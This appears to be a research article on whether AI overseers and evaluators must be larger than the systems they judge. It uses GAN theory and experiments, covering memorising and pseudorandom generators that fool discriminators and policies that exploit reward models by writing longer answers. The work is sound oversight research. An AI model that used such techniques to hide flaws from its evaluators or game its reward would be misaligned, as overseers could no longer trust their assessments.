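# Must Overseers Be Larger Than the Systems They Evaluate? Evidence from Adversarial Training

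## What would it mean for an overseer to outscale the system it evaluates?

AI developers often train one model on the verdicts of another, called an evaluator. An evaluator is also an overseer when its verdicts are used to train, correct or restrain the other system, and people can be overseers too. A known weakness of this kind of training is that it reinforces whatever raises the evaluator's score, whether that is the quality the developers wanted or something the evaluator rewards by mistake. Does an evaluator have to be larger or more capable than the system it evaluates to keep such mistakes from dominating the training? The question becomes more pressing as AI systems approach, and in some tasks surpass, the abilities of the people and models that check them.

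The largest InstructGPT model, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was much larger than its evaluator. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and scored the answers of all three with reward models of 6 billion parameters. The capacity ratio, the evaluator's size divided by the size of the system it evaluates, was therefore about 4.6 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the largest. They used small reward models to save computation and because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, not because of a theory of oversight. Reward models have grown a good deal since then, as *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) notes, and the one in *Nemotron-Cascade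 2* (2026) has 235 billion parameters.

### Reward models, policies and scalable oversight

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the answer. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs by asking hired labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. The difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. A difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of 2 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

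The policy is the model that writes the answers. It produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards answers that score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ then maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

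where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. It makes sense only if the scores become less trustworthy as the answers move away from the kind on which the reward model learned.

Scalable oversight is research on supervising systems stronger than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes it as a proposed strategy for controlling future superintelligent systems, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists methods including debate, where models argue opposing sides before a judge, and self-critique, where a model points out flaws in its own answers. Researchers hope that an overseer need not be as capable as the system it oversees. If it had to be, nobody could supervise a system more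 capable than every available person and model.

### Four meanings of "outscale"

In the plainest sense, an overseer outscales the system it evaluates when it has more parameters, which puts the capacity ratio above 1. For some recent models, though, the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a language model with 550 billion parameters that uses only 55 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because it routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. If this model evaluated a conventional policy with 100 billion parameters, the capacity ratio would be 5.5 counting all its parameters and 0.55 counting only those used for each token.

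An evaluator might instead have had more training than the system it judges. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to adjust the parameters, rises with the number of active parameters and the amount of data, so two networks of the same size can differ in it many times over. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that initial training was shortened to 20 trillion tokens after the run became unstable, which lowered the training compute without changing the parameter count. In adversarial training, the experimenter can similarly give the evaluator several updates for each update of the system it judges.

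A third quantity is the amount of computation used for each judgement. The reward model for InstructGPT reads a prompt and an answer once and outputs a number. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text and can write out its reasoning first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) built two kinds of generative judge from the same family of models and at the same sizes. The "Answer-Only" judges output the letter of the better story, and the "Thinking" judges produce a reasoning trace before the letter. An experimenter can also run a judge 16 times on the same pair and take the majority verdict, which multiplies the computation by 16 without adding parameters.

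The last of the four is capability at the task, which is what people who worry about oversight mostly have in mind. It is also the hardest to measure. Engels treats oversight as a game between the overseer and the system it oversees and gives each side an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. On the usual scale, a side rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. In this model, a system's score at a particular oversight game rises with its general ability only over a middle range. Below that range the system is too weak to play the game, and above it more ability adds nothing. A generally stronger overseer may therefore have no advantage in a given game.

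Capability also depends on the task. A reward model with 6 billion parameters has to rank answers, and it can do this fairly well even when no model of its size could write them. Parameter count is not a direct measure of this ability, so an experiment that varies only the sizes of two networks is relevant to oversight to the extent that larger networks are better judges. Whether they are needs separate evidence.

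### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim that an overseer *must* outscale the system it evaluates means that a larger evaluator is necessary, so a single smaller evaluator that does the job would refute it. A separate claim is that a larger evaluator is *sufficient*, meaning that its advantage in scale secures a good outcome whatever else is true. This would be false if a smaller policy learned to exploit even one larger evaluator. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a larger evaluator might be necessary but still fail because it was trained on bad labels.

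Much of the evidence one could gather supports neither claim. If an experimenter trains the same policy against judges of five sizes and the larger judges yield better policies, the result shows that size helps, at least over the range tested. It does not show whether the smallest judge was already good enough for its purpose, or whether the largest would remain reliable under longer training. Each of the three claims can also be stated in terms of parameters, training compute, computation per judgement or capability, and the answer may differ among these measures.

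Any test also needs a measure of success that is independent of the evaluator being tested, because a policy that has learned to exploit its reward model scores highly on that reward model.

### Generative adversarial networks as a test case

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, meet that requirement unusually well. In a GAN, one network produces samples, such as images, and another judges them. Researchers choose the size of each network and have deliberately varied both. They can then score the results with a separate measure. Researchers can't adjust the size of human overseers in this way, and each additional run with the largest language models is expensive.

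Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator, $D$, takes a sample $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. Training pulls a single quantity in opposite directions:

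$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples values near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples values near 0. Updates to the discriminator raise $V$ and updates to the generator lower it, in a loop:

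1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of random inputs, and run the random inputs through the generator.
2. Adjust the discriminator's parameters slightly so that $V$ rises on these two batches. Carry out steps 1 and 2 $k$ times; Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, the cheapest option.
3. Draw new random inputs, hold the discriminator fixed, and adjust the generator's parameters slightly so that $V$ falls.
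4. Go back to step 1.

Step 3 works because the discriminator is differentiable, so one can compute how to change each pixel of a generated image slightly to raise $D$, then pass that information back to the generator's parameters. The generator never receives a real image. As Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out, it learns about the data only through the discriminator, much as a policy learns what people like only through its reward model. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ then gives the generator very little gradient to learn from, so practitioners usually train it to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

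For a fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator. Take any one sample $x$, and write $p_{\text{real}}$ for its density in the real data and $p_{\text{gen}}$ for its density among the generator's outputs. The contribution of $x$ to $V$ is $p_{\text{real}} \log D + p_{\text{gen}} \log(1 - D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

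An image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output should get a value of 0.75. If the two distributions are identical, every image gets 0.5.

Training continues until the generator wins, which *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) defines as the point where the discriminator can do no better than random guessing. If the discriminator is optimal, the generator wins only when its distribution equals the real one, and the value of $V$ is then $-\log 4$. For any other generator, $V$ is higher by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. A win against a suboptimal discriminator is ambiguous, because the samples may match the real data or the discriminator may be unable to represent the difference.

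Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. For the discriminator, "enough" means enough to represent $D^*$, and the proof does not compare its parameter count with the generator's. In the early years, the discriminator was usually the deeper network, according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. The tutorial suggests that this may be because estimating the ratio of densities well matters a great deal, or because practitioners saw little benefit in enlarging generators that were not using the capacity they had. If the second explanation is right, the habit is not evidence that a discriminator needs to be larger.

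### Measuring the distance to the real data

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for any two distributions that do not overlap, however far apart they are, so it cannot show that a generator is getting closer to the real data. The Wasserstein distance can show this progress. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) informally defines this work as the mass moved times the distance it travels. If all the real data sit at the point 0 and all the generated data at a point $t$, the Wasserstein distance is $|t|$, which shrinks smoothly as the generator improves.

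A discriminator comes into this through an equivalent formula, which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, used to build a new kind of GAN:

$$W = \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)]$$

Here $f$ gives each sample a score, and the distance is the largest gap between the average scores of real and generated samples that any permitted $f$ can produce. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs for two inputs never differ by more than the distance between the inputs, so its slope stays between -1 and 1. Without this limit, one could make the gap arbitrarily large by multiplying all the scores by a large number. In the example with the points 0 and $t$, for positive $t$, the function $f(x) = -x$ is 1-Lipschitz and gives a gap of exactly $t$.

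In a Wasserstein GAN, a network called the critic serves as $f$. It outputs an unbounded score, whereas an ordinary discriminator outputs a probability. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update. They bounded its slope by clamping every parameter between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the Lipschitz condition. The formula takes the best of all 1-Lipschitz functions, but a finite critic can represent only some of them. Limiting the slope does not guarantee that the network has found the best $f$, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions, so the evaluator's capacity matters here too.

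Most experiments on images report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). FID is computed by passing real and generated images through an image-recognition network called Inception and measuring how far apart the means and covariances of the resulting features are. Lower scores are better. The generator gets no feedback from Inception, so FID is an independent evaluator, but it is a rough one because two sets of images can have the same feature means and covariances and still differ in other ways.

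### Mode collapse, training collapse and exploitation

Not every failure in adversarial training has to do with the size of the evaluator. In mode collapse, the generator's output loses variety. A generator trained on handwritten digits might produce flawless images of the digit 1 and nothing else. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, for instance when a generator's images keep showing the same dog from different angles. In one toy problem it illustrates, the generator produces one cluster of the data at a time and moves to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

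Training collapse is a sudden breakdown of training. A GAN that has been producing better and better faces starts to produce noise and does not recover. Heusel and colleagues observed runs in which FID stopped improving and then diverged. They addressed this by giving the two networks different learning rates, which changes how fast each one adapts but not its size. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom, 2019) treats non-convergence and mode collapse as separate but often linked problems. If a run with a small discriminator breaks down, the experimenter therefore has to ask whether a different learning rate would have prevented the breakdown.

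Exploitation is a rise in the evaluator's score without any improvement in what the score is meant to measure. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against one of the reward models tended to gain reward by writing longer answers. Training may look healthy while this happens, with a stable loss and a rising score, so detecting it takes a second evaluator. Raychev and colleagues rate each policy with both the judge that trains it and a fixed reference judge of 32 billion parameters, then check where the two sets of ratings diverge. The reference judge is itself a trained model, so a policy could in principle get high scores from both judges and still write worse stories.

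## What can a generator hide from a discriminator of limited size?

A generator can win against a small discriminator while its samples are very different from the real data. Theorists have worked out how large the remaining difference can be and whether a bigger discriminator would detect it. The answers depend on the kind of generator as well as the number of parameters in each network.

### Neural-net distance

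The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance describe training against an ideal discriminator with unlimited data. Arora and colleagues showed that both can be large even between a distribution and a finite sample drawn from it. They used a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions (the many-dimensional version of the bell curve), scaled so that a typical point lies about 1 from the centre. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and a random sample from it is $\log 2$, the maximum possible. The Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 if the sample size grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$. Two random points from this distribution are about 1.4 apart, so a new point usually has no close neighbour in the sample.

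GAN training compares samples, so it needs a distance that comes out nearly the same on samples as on the full distributions. Arora and colleagues defined one by ignoring every difference that a network of a given size cannot detect. Let $\mathcal{F}_p$ be the set of discriminators with a given architecture, $p$ parameters and outputs between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the neural-net distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

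$$d_{\text{NN}}(\mu,\nu) = \max_{D \in \mathcal{F}_p} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}[D(x)] \right|$$

The distance is the largest gap between a discriminator's average output on real images and its average output on generated ones, across all discriminators in the set. A discriminator that averages 0.62 on real images and 0.57 on generated ones, for example, has a gap of 0.05. If an image is equally likely to be real or generated and the distance is $\varepsilon$, no discriminator in the set can identify the source more than $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$ of the time, which is 55% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

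A large neural-net distance proves that two distributions differ, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a small one may only mean that the discriminators are too weak.

### Why a memorised sample can pass

Arora and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives the number of samples at which the neural-net distance becomes reliable. Draw $m$ points from each of two distributions. There is a constant $C$ such that, if

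$$m \ge \frac{C\,p \log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then the distance between the two samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the distance between the full distributions, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$. The number $L$ limits how quickly a discriminator's output can change as its parameters change.

The proof works by counting discriminators. Take a single discriminator first, and compare its average output on $m$ random points with its true average. By a standard inequality, the chance that they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 points, that is about four in a billion. There are infinitely many discriminators, but those with nearly identical parameters give nearly identical outputs, so it is enough to check a fine grid of parameter settings. A grid in $p$ dimensions has roughly $(L/\varepsilon)^p$ points. Adding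 up the chances of failure over the whole grid gives about

$$e^{\,p \log(L/\varepsilon) - 2m\varepsilon^2}$$

which becomes tiny once $m$ is a few times larger than $p \log(L/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of discriminators to check, and the sample has to grow in proportion to $p$ to keep up.

This helps training because a moderate sample is enough to estimate the objective. It also limits what the discriminator can detect, as Arora and colleagues state in Corollary 3.2. Suppose a generator memorises $m$ real images and outputs one of them at random. Its distribution is then a sample from the real one. If $m$ is about $p/\varepsilon^2$, up to constants and logarithms, then by the same counting argument every discriminator with $p$ parameters gives almost the same average output on both. So a discriminator of that size cannot tell a distribution of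 unlimited variety from one that contains only $m$ different images.

Showing the discriminator more real images would not fix this, because the corollary compares the memorised list with the real distribution itself, which amounts to giving the discriminator unlimited real data. More images would let it estimate its average output on real images more precisely, but that average is already within $\varepsilon$ of its average on the memorised ones. Longer training would not help either, because the bound covers every setting of the $p$ parameters. A larger discriminator could help, since one big enough to store the memorised list could reject every image on it.

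### How large a generator is enough to win

Memorisation also lets the generator secure a near-equilibrium, in which neither network can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its parameters. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to another. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether GAN training could be unstable for the same reason.

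Theorem 4.2 assumes only that a generator with $p$ parameters can learn to produce any single image, or something very close to it. An infinite collection of such generators, each producing its own image, could reproduce the real data exactly. The theorem shows that a random selection of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ of them, again ignoring constants and logarithms, is enough to leave every discriminator with $p$ parameters with no better response than to output 1/2 for every image, which is random guessing.

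Theorem 4.3 combines this collection into one network with one extra layer. Part of the random input selects a number $i$, and a small selector circuit switches off every component except the $i$-th by feeding the others a large negative input. The combined network contains about $p/\varepsilon^2$ components with $p$ parameters each, so it has about $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters in total.

For a discriminator with $p = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms:

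- The memorised list needs about $10^6 / 0.01 = 10^8$ images.
- The combined generator needs about $10^{12} / 0.01 = 10^{14}$ parameters.

Real images can differ in 100 independent yes-or-no features, which gives about $10^{30}$ combinations. A list of $10^8$ images contains almost none of them, yet the discriminator would correctly guess whether an image is real or generated at most 55% of the time.

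Both numbers are sufficient sizes for the generator, but neither is a minimum. Although the generator in this construction is a hundred million times larger than its discriminator, the theorem does not imply that a smaller generator would fail to fool it. The construction wastefully uses a whole network to produce each image. A table of $10^8$ colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, holds about $3 \times 10^{11}$ numbers, so a generator that looked images up could be hundreds of times smaller. A generator that had learned the real distribution might be smaller still.

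Arora and colleagues also tested a small mixture, training five generators and five discriminators together on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They used the Inception Score, which rates image quality and variety, with higher scores being better. The mixture scored 7.72, while an ordinary pair of networks scored 7.16. A single pair with five times as many parameters, roughly matching the mixture, reached only 7.34 even after a search over 27 training settings. The comparison doesn't show whether the generators or the discriminators were responsible for the gain, because both grew, but it does show that the arrangement of the parameters mattered as well as their number.

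### Differences that no feasible discriminator can find

A memorising generator has to be large because its list is long. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, concluded that if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, a small generator can hide a large difference from a discriminator much bigger than itself.

The assumption concerns pseudorandom generators, which are fixed procedures that stretch a short string of random bits into a longer one. Suppose the procedure turns 50 random bits into 200. It can produce at most $2^{50}$ different outputs, one for each input, which is about one in $10^{45}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible 200-bit strings. If each bit is written as −1 or 1, any two different strings are at least 2 apart. Turning the distribution of truly random strings into that of the procedure's outputs would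 therefore mean moving almost all the probability a distance of at least 2, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is very nearly 2 or more.

A test could recognize the procedure's outputs by checking against a list of them all, but the list would have about $10^{15}$ entries, or $10^{90}$ with 300 input bits. A procedure is pseudorandom if no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing. More exactly, as the number $m$ of input bits grows, every polynomial-size test's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than $1/m$, $1/m^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/m$.

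In a *local* pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, however long the input is. The best-known candidate comes from the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. For each output bit, pick a few input positions at random and apply the same simple rule to the bits there. One popular rule reads five bits and computes

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus (x_4 \wedge x_5)$$

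where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and $\wedge$ gives 1 only if both are. From the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 it produces a 1. Locality matters here because a tiny network can compute each output bit. A neural network could also imitate an ordinary pseudorandom generator, but its output might then change exponentially fast with its input, and the generator would come from a more powerful family of networks than the discriminator.

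Chen and colleagues build a GAN generator around such a procedure. Its first layers turn Gaussian noise into bits that are almost always exactly −1 or 1, and the local rule stretches them into a longer string. Later layers read blocks of this string as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1, then pass the numbers through a network that would produce the target distribution perfectly if they were truly random.

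If local pseudorandom generators exist, the resulting generator needs only a constant number of layers and polynomially many parameters. Its output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, but no discriminator whose size and slope are at most polynomial can detect this. This holds even if the discriminator has many more layers than the generator and its size is any fixed power of the generator's. The target can be almost any distribution that a constant-depth network can produce, as long as the distribution is not concentrated around a few points. Unlimited data would not help the discriminator, because the result concerns exact averages.

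Chen and colleagues also ran a small test with the five-bit rule, 50 input bits and 200 output bits. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, and none learned to separate the outputs from random strings. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a network of that size might be able to represent the difference even if training failed to find it.

Such a difference may not matter. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the target in Wasserstein distance may be too strong a goal. If no feasible computation can tell generated samples from real ones, the generated samples should work equally well for people and for any practical application. On that view, the failures that matter are those that a larger but still feasible evaluator could have caught, such as the memorised list.

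### Is the cryptographic assumption still plausible?

Nobody has proved that local pseudorandom generators exist, and a proof would be hard to find. Chen and colleagues show that even a much weaker result would settle a major open problem about the power of circuits. It would be enough to prove that one explicit generator, with somewhat more outputs than inputs, fools discriminators of constant depth and barely more than linear size. *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials* (2026) constructs, without unproven assumptions, pseudorandom generators that fool low-degree polynomials and certain small constant-depth circuits, but these tests are much more limited than general neural networks.

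The case for Goldreich's construction rests on proofs that several broad families of algorithms, including attacks based on linear algebra, cannot break it. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (Tan and Vasudevan, 2025) strengthens the case by showing how to convert any efficient test that recognises the construction's outputs into an algorithm that recovers the input from a longer output. So if recovering the input is hard, shorter outputs must look random. Earlier proofs required a rule with at least one input bit whose change always flips the output, but this one works for any rule that reads a fixed number of bits.

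They also note that known algorithms break any five-bit rule once the output is much longer than about $n^{1.5}$ bits, where $n$ is the input length. A random choice of positions will also occasionally repeat, which makes two output bits match and gives a test a small advantage. An earlier method removes this advantage by processing the output further, but it makes each output bit depend on more input bits.

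Cryptographers had conjectured that XOR-MAJ, a rule that combines a parity with a majority vote, would be secure whenever the chosen positions overlapped very little. The most direct challenge came from Hair and Sahai, who refuted this in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) by constructing patterns of positions that overlap very little but allow an efficient test to recognise the outputs almost every time. OpenAI's Codex, running ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra, found the underlying code. Błasiok, Lou, Rosen and Sudan had already found a similar failure for a related problem with noisy equations in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026).

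These attacks exploit specially built patterns and do not break the version with random positions, whose security Hair and Sahai rely on for a new encryption scheme. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) also relies on the conjecture that a suitable version of Goldreich's construction is secure. Chen and colleagues assume only that at least one secure local generator exists, so the attacks do not refute their assumption. The attacks do show that little overlap between positions is not enough to guarantee security.

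### Discriminators matched to a generator family

The generators in these results can memorise lists or compute cryptographic functions. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) restricted the generator to a known family and designed discriminators specifically for it. They required that, for any two distributions in the family, the distance measured by the discriminators be small only if the Wasserstein distance is also small. A generator that passes such a discriminator cannot have dropped much of the variety in the data.

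When a generator produces Gaussian distributions, a matched discriminator can be much smaller than the generator. A generator that can produce any Gaussian in $d$ dimensions needs about $d^2 + d$ parameters to shift and stretch its random input. Bai and colleagues proved that a single artificial neuron with $d + 1$ parameters is an adequate discriminator, provided the distributions' means and spreads stay within fixed limits. The neuron measures how far each point lies along a chosen direction and outputs zero for points below a threshold. This is enough because two different Gaussians always differ in mean or spread along some direction. In 1,000 dimensions, the generator has about a million parameters and the discriminator has 1,001, a capacity ratio of about 0.001. However, the gap that the neuron detects may be smaller than the Wasserstein distance by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or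 32 in this example, and by more if the Gaussians are much wider in some directions than in others.

Arora and colleagues' corollary implies that a memorised list of roughly 100,000 points would fool this neuron at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This does not contradict the result for Gaussian generators, because they cannot output such a list.

Bai and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee for invertible neural networks, whose random input can be recovered from their output. The best way to tell two distributions apart is to compare the probability of a sample under each. Running an invertible network's layers backwards, and correcting for how much they stretch or compress space, gives this probability. The discriminator must do this for two distributions, so it needs roughly twice as many parameters as the generator, but at most two more layers. Such generators can produce exponentially many separate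 clusters of data, and training against this discriminator still ensures that most of them appear in the output. A further theorem covers generators whose outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which is closer to how researchers think of natural images.

The guarantees require the real data to come from the same family as the generator, which is doubtful for photographs. They also require some restriction on that family. Bai and colleagues note that arbitrary networks can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no polynomial-time test could distinguish from random ones.

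### Size, ratio and what training finds

The limit on memorisation depends on the discriminator's absolute size. The memorisation argument requires $p/\varepsilon^2$ images, a figure that does not depend on the generator's size, so doubling the discriminator doubles the number of images required, whichever network is larger. Arora and colleagues mention a follow-up by Arora and Zhang that confirmed the lack of variety in experiments.

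In these cases, whether a discriminator is adequate depends on knowledge of the generator's structure, and no single capacity ratio separates safe discriminators from unsafe ones. A discriminator a thousand times smaller than its generator is adequate for Gaussians, while one far larger than its generator fails against a local pseudorandom generator, if the assumption holds. At least as far as these theorems go, being larger than the system it evaluates is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for an overseer.

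These results all concern what networks can represent, but training may find something else. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simple example in which one player picks a number $x$ to make $xy$ small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players repeatedly take small steps in the direction that helps them, with step size $\eta$, each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, so they spiral outwards.

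Harmful generators may be equally hard for training to reach. Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce their cryptographic generator. Bai and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety in GAN output in practice comes more from poor optimisation than from discriminators that are too small. In their experiments on simple two-dimensional curves, generators and discriminators of almost equal size learned the data well, and the distance measured by the discriminators followed the Wasserstein distance during training. They also note that a separately trained discriminator can often recognise the output of a finished GAN, so a network that could detect the generator existed but the original training had not found it.

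Finding such a discriminator may sometimes be infeasible. Hair and Sahai's encryption scheme hides one of their breakable patterns among a much larger number of random ones. Anyone who knows where the breakable pattern is can recognise the outputs with a small, quick test. If Hair and Sahai's conjectures hold, nobody else can recognise them efficiently.

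## What happened when researchers varied the sizes of the two networks?

In theory, a generator can fool a small discriminator with a limited set of images. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training produces such a generator. Since 2017, several groups have changed the size of one or both networks and measured the results without using the discriminator from training.

### Enlarging only the discriminator

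To find out whether a generator lacks variety, one has to estimate how many different images it can produce. Nobody can search hundreds of thousands of images for repeats by eye. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, got around this with the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, if a generator produces $N$ different images equally often, the chance of at least one duplicate among $M$ samples is about

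$$1 - e^{-M^2/2N}$$

The test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 or so closest pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, the generator probably has a range of no more than about $s^2$ images.

The rule in the last step rounds up, giving 160,000 images for batches of 400 when the formula gives about 115,000. A poor measure of similarity also raises the estimate because it misses some duplicates. The estimate can be too low if the generator strongly favours a few images. A generator that produced one picture 10% of the time and never repeated any other would usually show a duplicate within 20 samples, although Arora and Zhang point out that this would itself be a fault.

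Researchers applied the test to DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, after training it on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At least half of the batches of 400 faces contained a duplicate, and so did 90% of the batches of 640. The generator's range was therefore below about 160,000 faces, fewer than the training set contains. The training images closest to the duplicates showed visibly different faces, so the generator had not simply memorised the photographs. On CIFAR-10, a more advanced model called Stacked GAN produced duplicate cars in batches of only 50, which implies a range of about 2,500 cars.

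Arora and Zhang then varied the discriminator's size and kept the generator and the other settings fixed. They trained DCGANs with eight different five-layer discriminators. The first layer ranged from 16 to 128 channels (the feature maps that a convolutional layer computes), and the other layers widened in proportion. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the largest discriminator had about 64 times as many as the smallest. The estimated number of different faces grew almost linearly with the discriminator's size and then levelled off.

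The support-size theorem says that a generator can fool a discriminator with a range roughly proportional to the discriminator's size, and training produced a similar pattern in this experiment. But the evidence is limited. Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test and suggest that the plateau may have come from widening the discriminator without deepening it. The fixed-size generator could also have reached its own limit. Factors other than size also affected variety. ALI, a GAN with a different training scheme and a discriminator about the same size as DCGAN's, had a range of about a million faces.

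A count of distinct images doesn't show what a small discriminator has missed. In *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019) studied this with two extra discriminators that served as independent evaluators. They kept the generator's architecture fixed and gave the training discriminator between 8 and 256 channels, a roughly thousandfold range in parameters. They trained each GAN for 500,000 steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CelebA. Alongside each GAN, they trained an *auxiliary* discriminator that used the same data and loss but had a different random start and sent no gradients to the generator. After training, they fitted an *independent* discriminator from scratch to the finished generator's output.

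Wider training discriminators generally led to better generators, as measured by the auxiliary and independent discriminators. This was true whether the auxiliary and independent discriminators matched the training discriminator's width or always had 64 channels. FID agreed fairly well with the independent discriminator on CIFAR-10.

With few channels, the generator exploited its discriminator, driving its own loss to zero without reducing the distance that the auxiliary discriminator measured. The auxiliary discriminator had the same architecture as the exploited one but could still detect the difference, so a lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Adlam and colleagues attribute the failure to an interaction between capacity and optimisation. One possible explanation is that the generator keeps moving towards whatever its own discriminator currently misses, and a small discriminator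 cannot cover all of these gaps at once.

On CIFAR-10, the training discriminators did no better than random guessing at telling generated images from real images outside the training set. The generators still learned from them, and learned more from the wider ones, which also puzzled the researchers. A discriminator that gives useful feedback during training can evidently still be useless for testing the finished generator.

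### Changing the depth of both networks

If only the discriminator changes, the experiment cannot show whether the generator's size matters too. Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian (2021), in *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs*, varied both. They started by splitting the final error, the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the trained generator's output, into three parts:

$$W(\text{real}, \text{generated}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{optim}} + \varepsilon_{\text{estim}}$$

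The approximation error, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the smallest distance that any setting of the generator's parameters could achieve. The optimisation error, $\varepsilon_{\text{optim}}$, is the extra distance from training against a limited set of discriminators instead of all 1-Lipschitz functions. The estimation error, $\varepsilon_{\text{estim}}$, comes from the finite sample of real data.

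The optimisation error can be no larger than

$$T = \max_{G} \left[ W(\text{real}, G) - d_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{real}, G) \right]$$

where $d_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the neural-net distance for the available discriminators. $T$ is therefore the most that any generator in the family could hide from them. Enlarging the discriminator lowers $T$, because it can detect more. Enlarging the generator lowers the approximation error but can only keep $T$ the same or raise it, since the maximum then covers more generators. With finite data, a larger discriminator has a cost as well, because it can pick up accidental features of the sample, which adds to the bound on the total error. The theory does not determine which of these effects is largest.

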